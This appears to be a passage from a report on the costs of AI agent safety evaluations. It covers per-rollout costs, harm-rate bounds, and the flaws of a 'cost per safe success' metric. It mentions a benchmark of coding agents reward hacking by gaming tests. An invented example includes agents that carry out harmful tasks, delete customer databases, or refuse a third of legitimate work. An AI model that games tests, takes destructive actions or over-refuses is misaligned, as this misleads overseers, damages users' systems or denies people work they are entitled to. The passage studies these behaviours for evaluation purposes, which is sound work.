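- *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searches for harmless-looking requests that lead computer-use agents to cause harm. One search with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent began from 30 starting points and cost $415.44, of which running the agent took $387.67.
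- *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking, in which a coding agent games the tests instead of doing the job. Its 2,046 rollouts cost $38,904.

These figures also determine how rare a harm each test can rule out. If an agent does no harm in n independent rollouts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. (If the true rate is p, the probability of n safe rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.) The last column below applies this bound to a budget of $1,000 per agent.

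| Test | Average cost per rollout | Rollouts for $1,000 | Harm rate that $1,000 can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, GPT-6.1-Sol | $0.032 | 31,250 | 0.01% |
| SecProbe | $0.79 | 1,266 | 0.24% |
| ORBIT, coding test | $0.82 | 1,220 | 0.25% |
| CLASHarness, ten models | $1.96 | 510 | 0.6% |
| *When Benign Inputs*, Claude Opus 4.5 | $3.01 | 332 | 0.9% |
| SpecBench | $19.01 | 53 | 5.7% |

The row for *When Benign Inputs* assumes that the reported average of 4.6 agent executions applies to all 30 starting points. The table compares only costs because the tests cover different harms and one isn't a test of conduct. The calculation applies only to the kind of task in the test.

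Averages can also hide big differences between agents. In SpecBench, 596 rollouts with OpenAI's Codex cost about $51 each, while 516 with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $3 each. *SpecBench* attributes Codex's cost to higher prices per token, but prices alone seem unlikely to explain a 16-fold gap. Token counts for each agent would help settle the question. Zheng and colleagues' estimate for Risky-Bench implies 21 cents per rollout, but it doesn't match their token counts and prices, as discussed in an earlier section.

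Researchers also include different things in their totals. ORBIT's machine bill covers experiments that the paper left out. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which uses one model to audit the behavior of another, reports about $44,000 for its main results, excluding development and discarded runs. A group could use that figure to budget for repeating the final experiments, but would probably need more for similar new research.

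Cost totals can also leave out later judging. In the same audit study, the judge and a second scorer that ran during the audits cost 2% to 5% as much as generating the audits. Two newer models later judged every transcript again, which the researchers estimate cost another $9,000 to $17,000. The evaluation logs don't include that spending, so a total based only on the logs would be too low by about a fifth or more.

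### Cost per safe success

A buyer may want one number that combines cost, task success and safety. The obvious candidate is cost per safe success, which is total spending divided by the number of rollouts in which the agent finished the task and stayed safe. This is the same as cost-of-pass (the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate), except that only safe successes count.

Dawson and Wood (2026) spent $345 on 771 rollouts for *StealthBench*, 18% of it on judges, and report a cost of $0.54 to $2.05 per safe success. That range excludes judging, and adding an equal share of the judging cost to each rollout would raise the lowest figure to about $0.70. It also excludes a model that refused every task, whose cost per safe success is undefined because it had none.

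The measure is better than cost per solved task because it gives an agent no credit for finishing a task by doing harm. But it has the same flaw as the web benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues criticize, since it scores a sensible refusal the same as a deleted database.

Suppose four agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. Of these, 900 are ordinary and 100 have no safe solution, so the right response is to stop. (All the numbers are invented.)

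- Agent A attempts every ordinary task at 10 cents each. It investigates the dangerous tasks before stopping, which costs 20 cents each.
- Agent B does the same ordinary work but carries out all 100 dangerous tasks at 10 cents each.
- Agent C handles the dangerous tasks as A does and costs only 9 cents per ordinary task, but three of its failures there delete a customer database.
- Agent D refuses anything that looks risky, at one cent each. It turns down all the dangerous tasks and 300 ordinary ones, and attempts the other 600 at 10 cents each.

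All four finish 90% of the ordinary tasks they attempt.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks finished safely | Rollouts with harm | Total cost | Cost per safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 0 | $110 | $0.136 |
| B | 810 | 100 | $100 | $0.123 |
| C | 810 | 3 | $101 | $0.125 |
| D | 540 | 0 | $64 | $0.119 |

Agent A does as much useful work as any of the others and no harm, but it comes last because its careful checks cost money and stopping doesn't improve its figure. B looks better because doing harm cost less than investigating. C deleted three databases, but this barely affects its figure because it happened in only three of 1,000 rollouts. A costs $9 more than C, so A is better value if the three deletions would do more than $9 of damage in total. D comes first, although it refused a third of the legitimate work, because its refusals cost almost nothing.

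Counting a justified stop as a safe success would only partly fix this. A's figure would fall to $0.121 and move ahead of B's, but C's would fall to $0.111 and D's to $0.100. The agent that deleted databases and the one that refused too much would still rank highest. Evaluators could add the cost of damage to the total, but they would need a price for each harm and each legitimate task left undone. Those prices depend on the customer. A deleted test database may take a few minutes of work to fix, but a deleted hospital database could endanger patients.

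Some benchmarks already record the outcomes separately. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests that can lead to harm, classifies each attempt as safe completion, deferral or unsafe action. Deferral means the agent stops and asks the user without having done anything unsafe, and it counts as a pass. Each agent gets five attempts per task, and the safety measure is based on whether it stays safe repeatedly, on the grounds that even one violation can do great damage. Feng and colleagues use a separate label for an agent that does no harm on a task with no safe solution, but they caution that the label doesn't show why the agent stopped.

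A report should also list capability in a separate column. With the Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed V³AST-Bench's harmless check on 97.2% of tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max did harm on 24.3% of eligible tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%.

Separate columns for harm, finished work and cost let a buyer choose among the four invented agents without putting a dollar value on every outcome. A buyer who can't accept any harm would rule out B and C, then decide whether the 270 extra tasks A finishes are worth another $46, or about 17 cents each.
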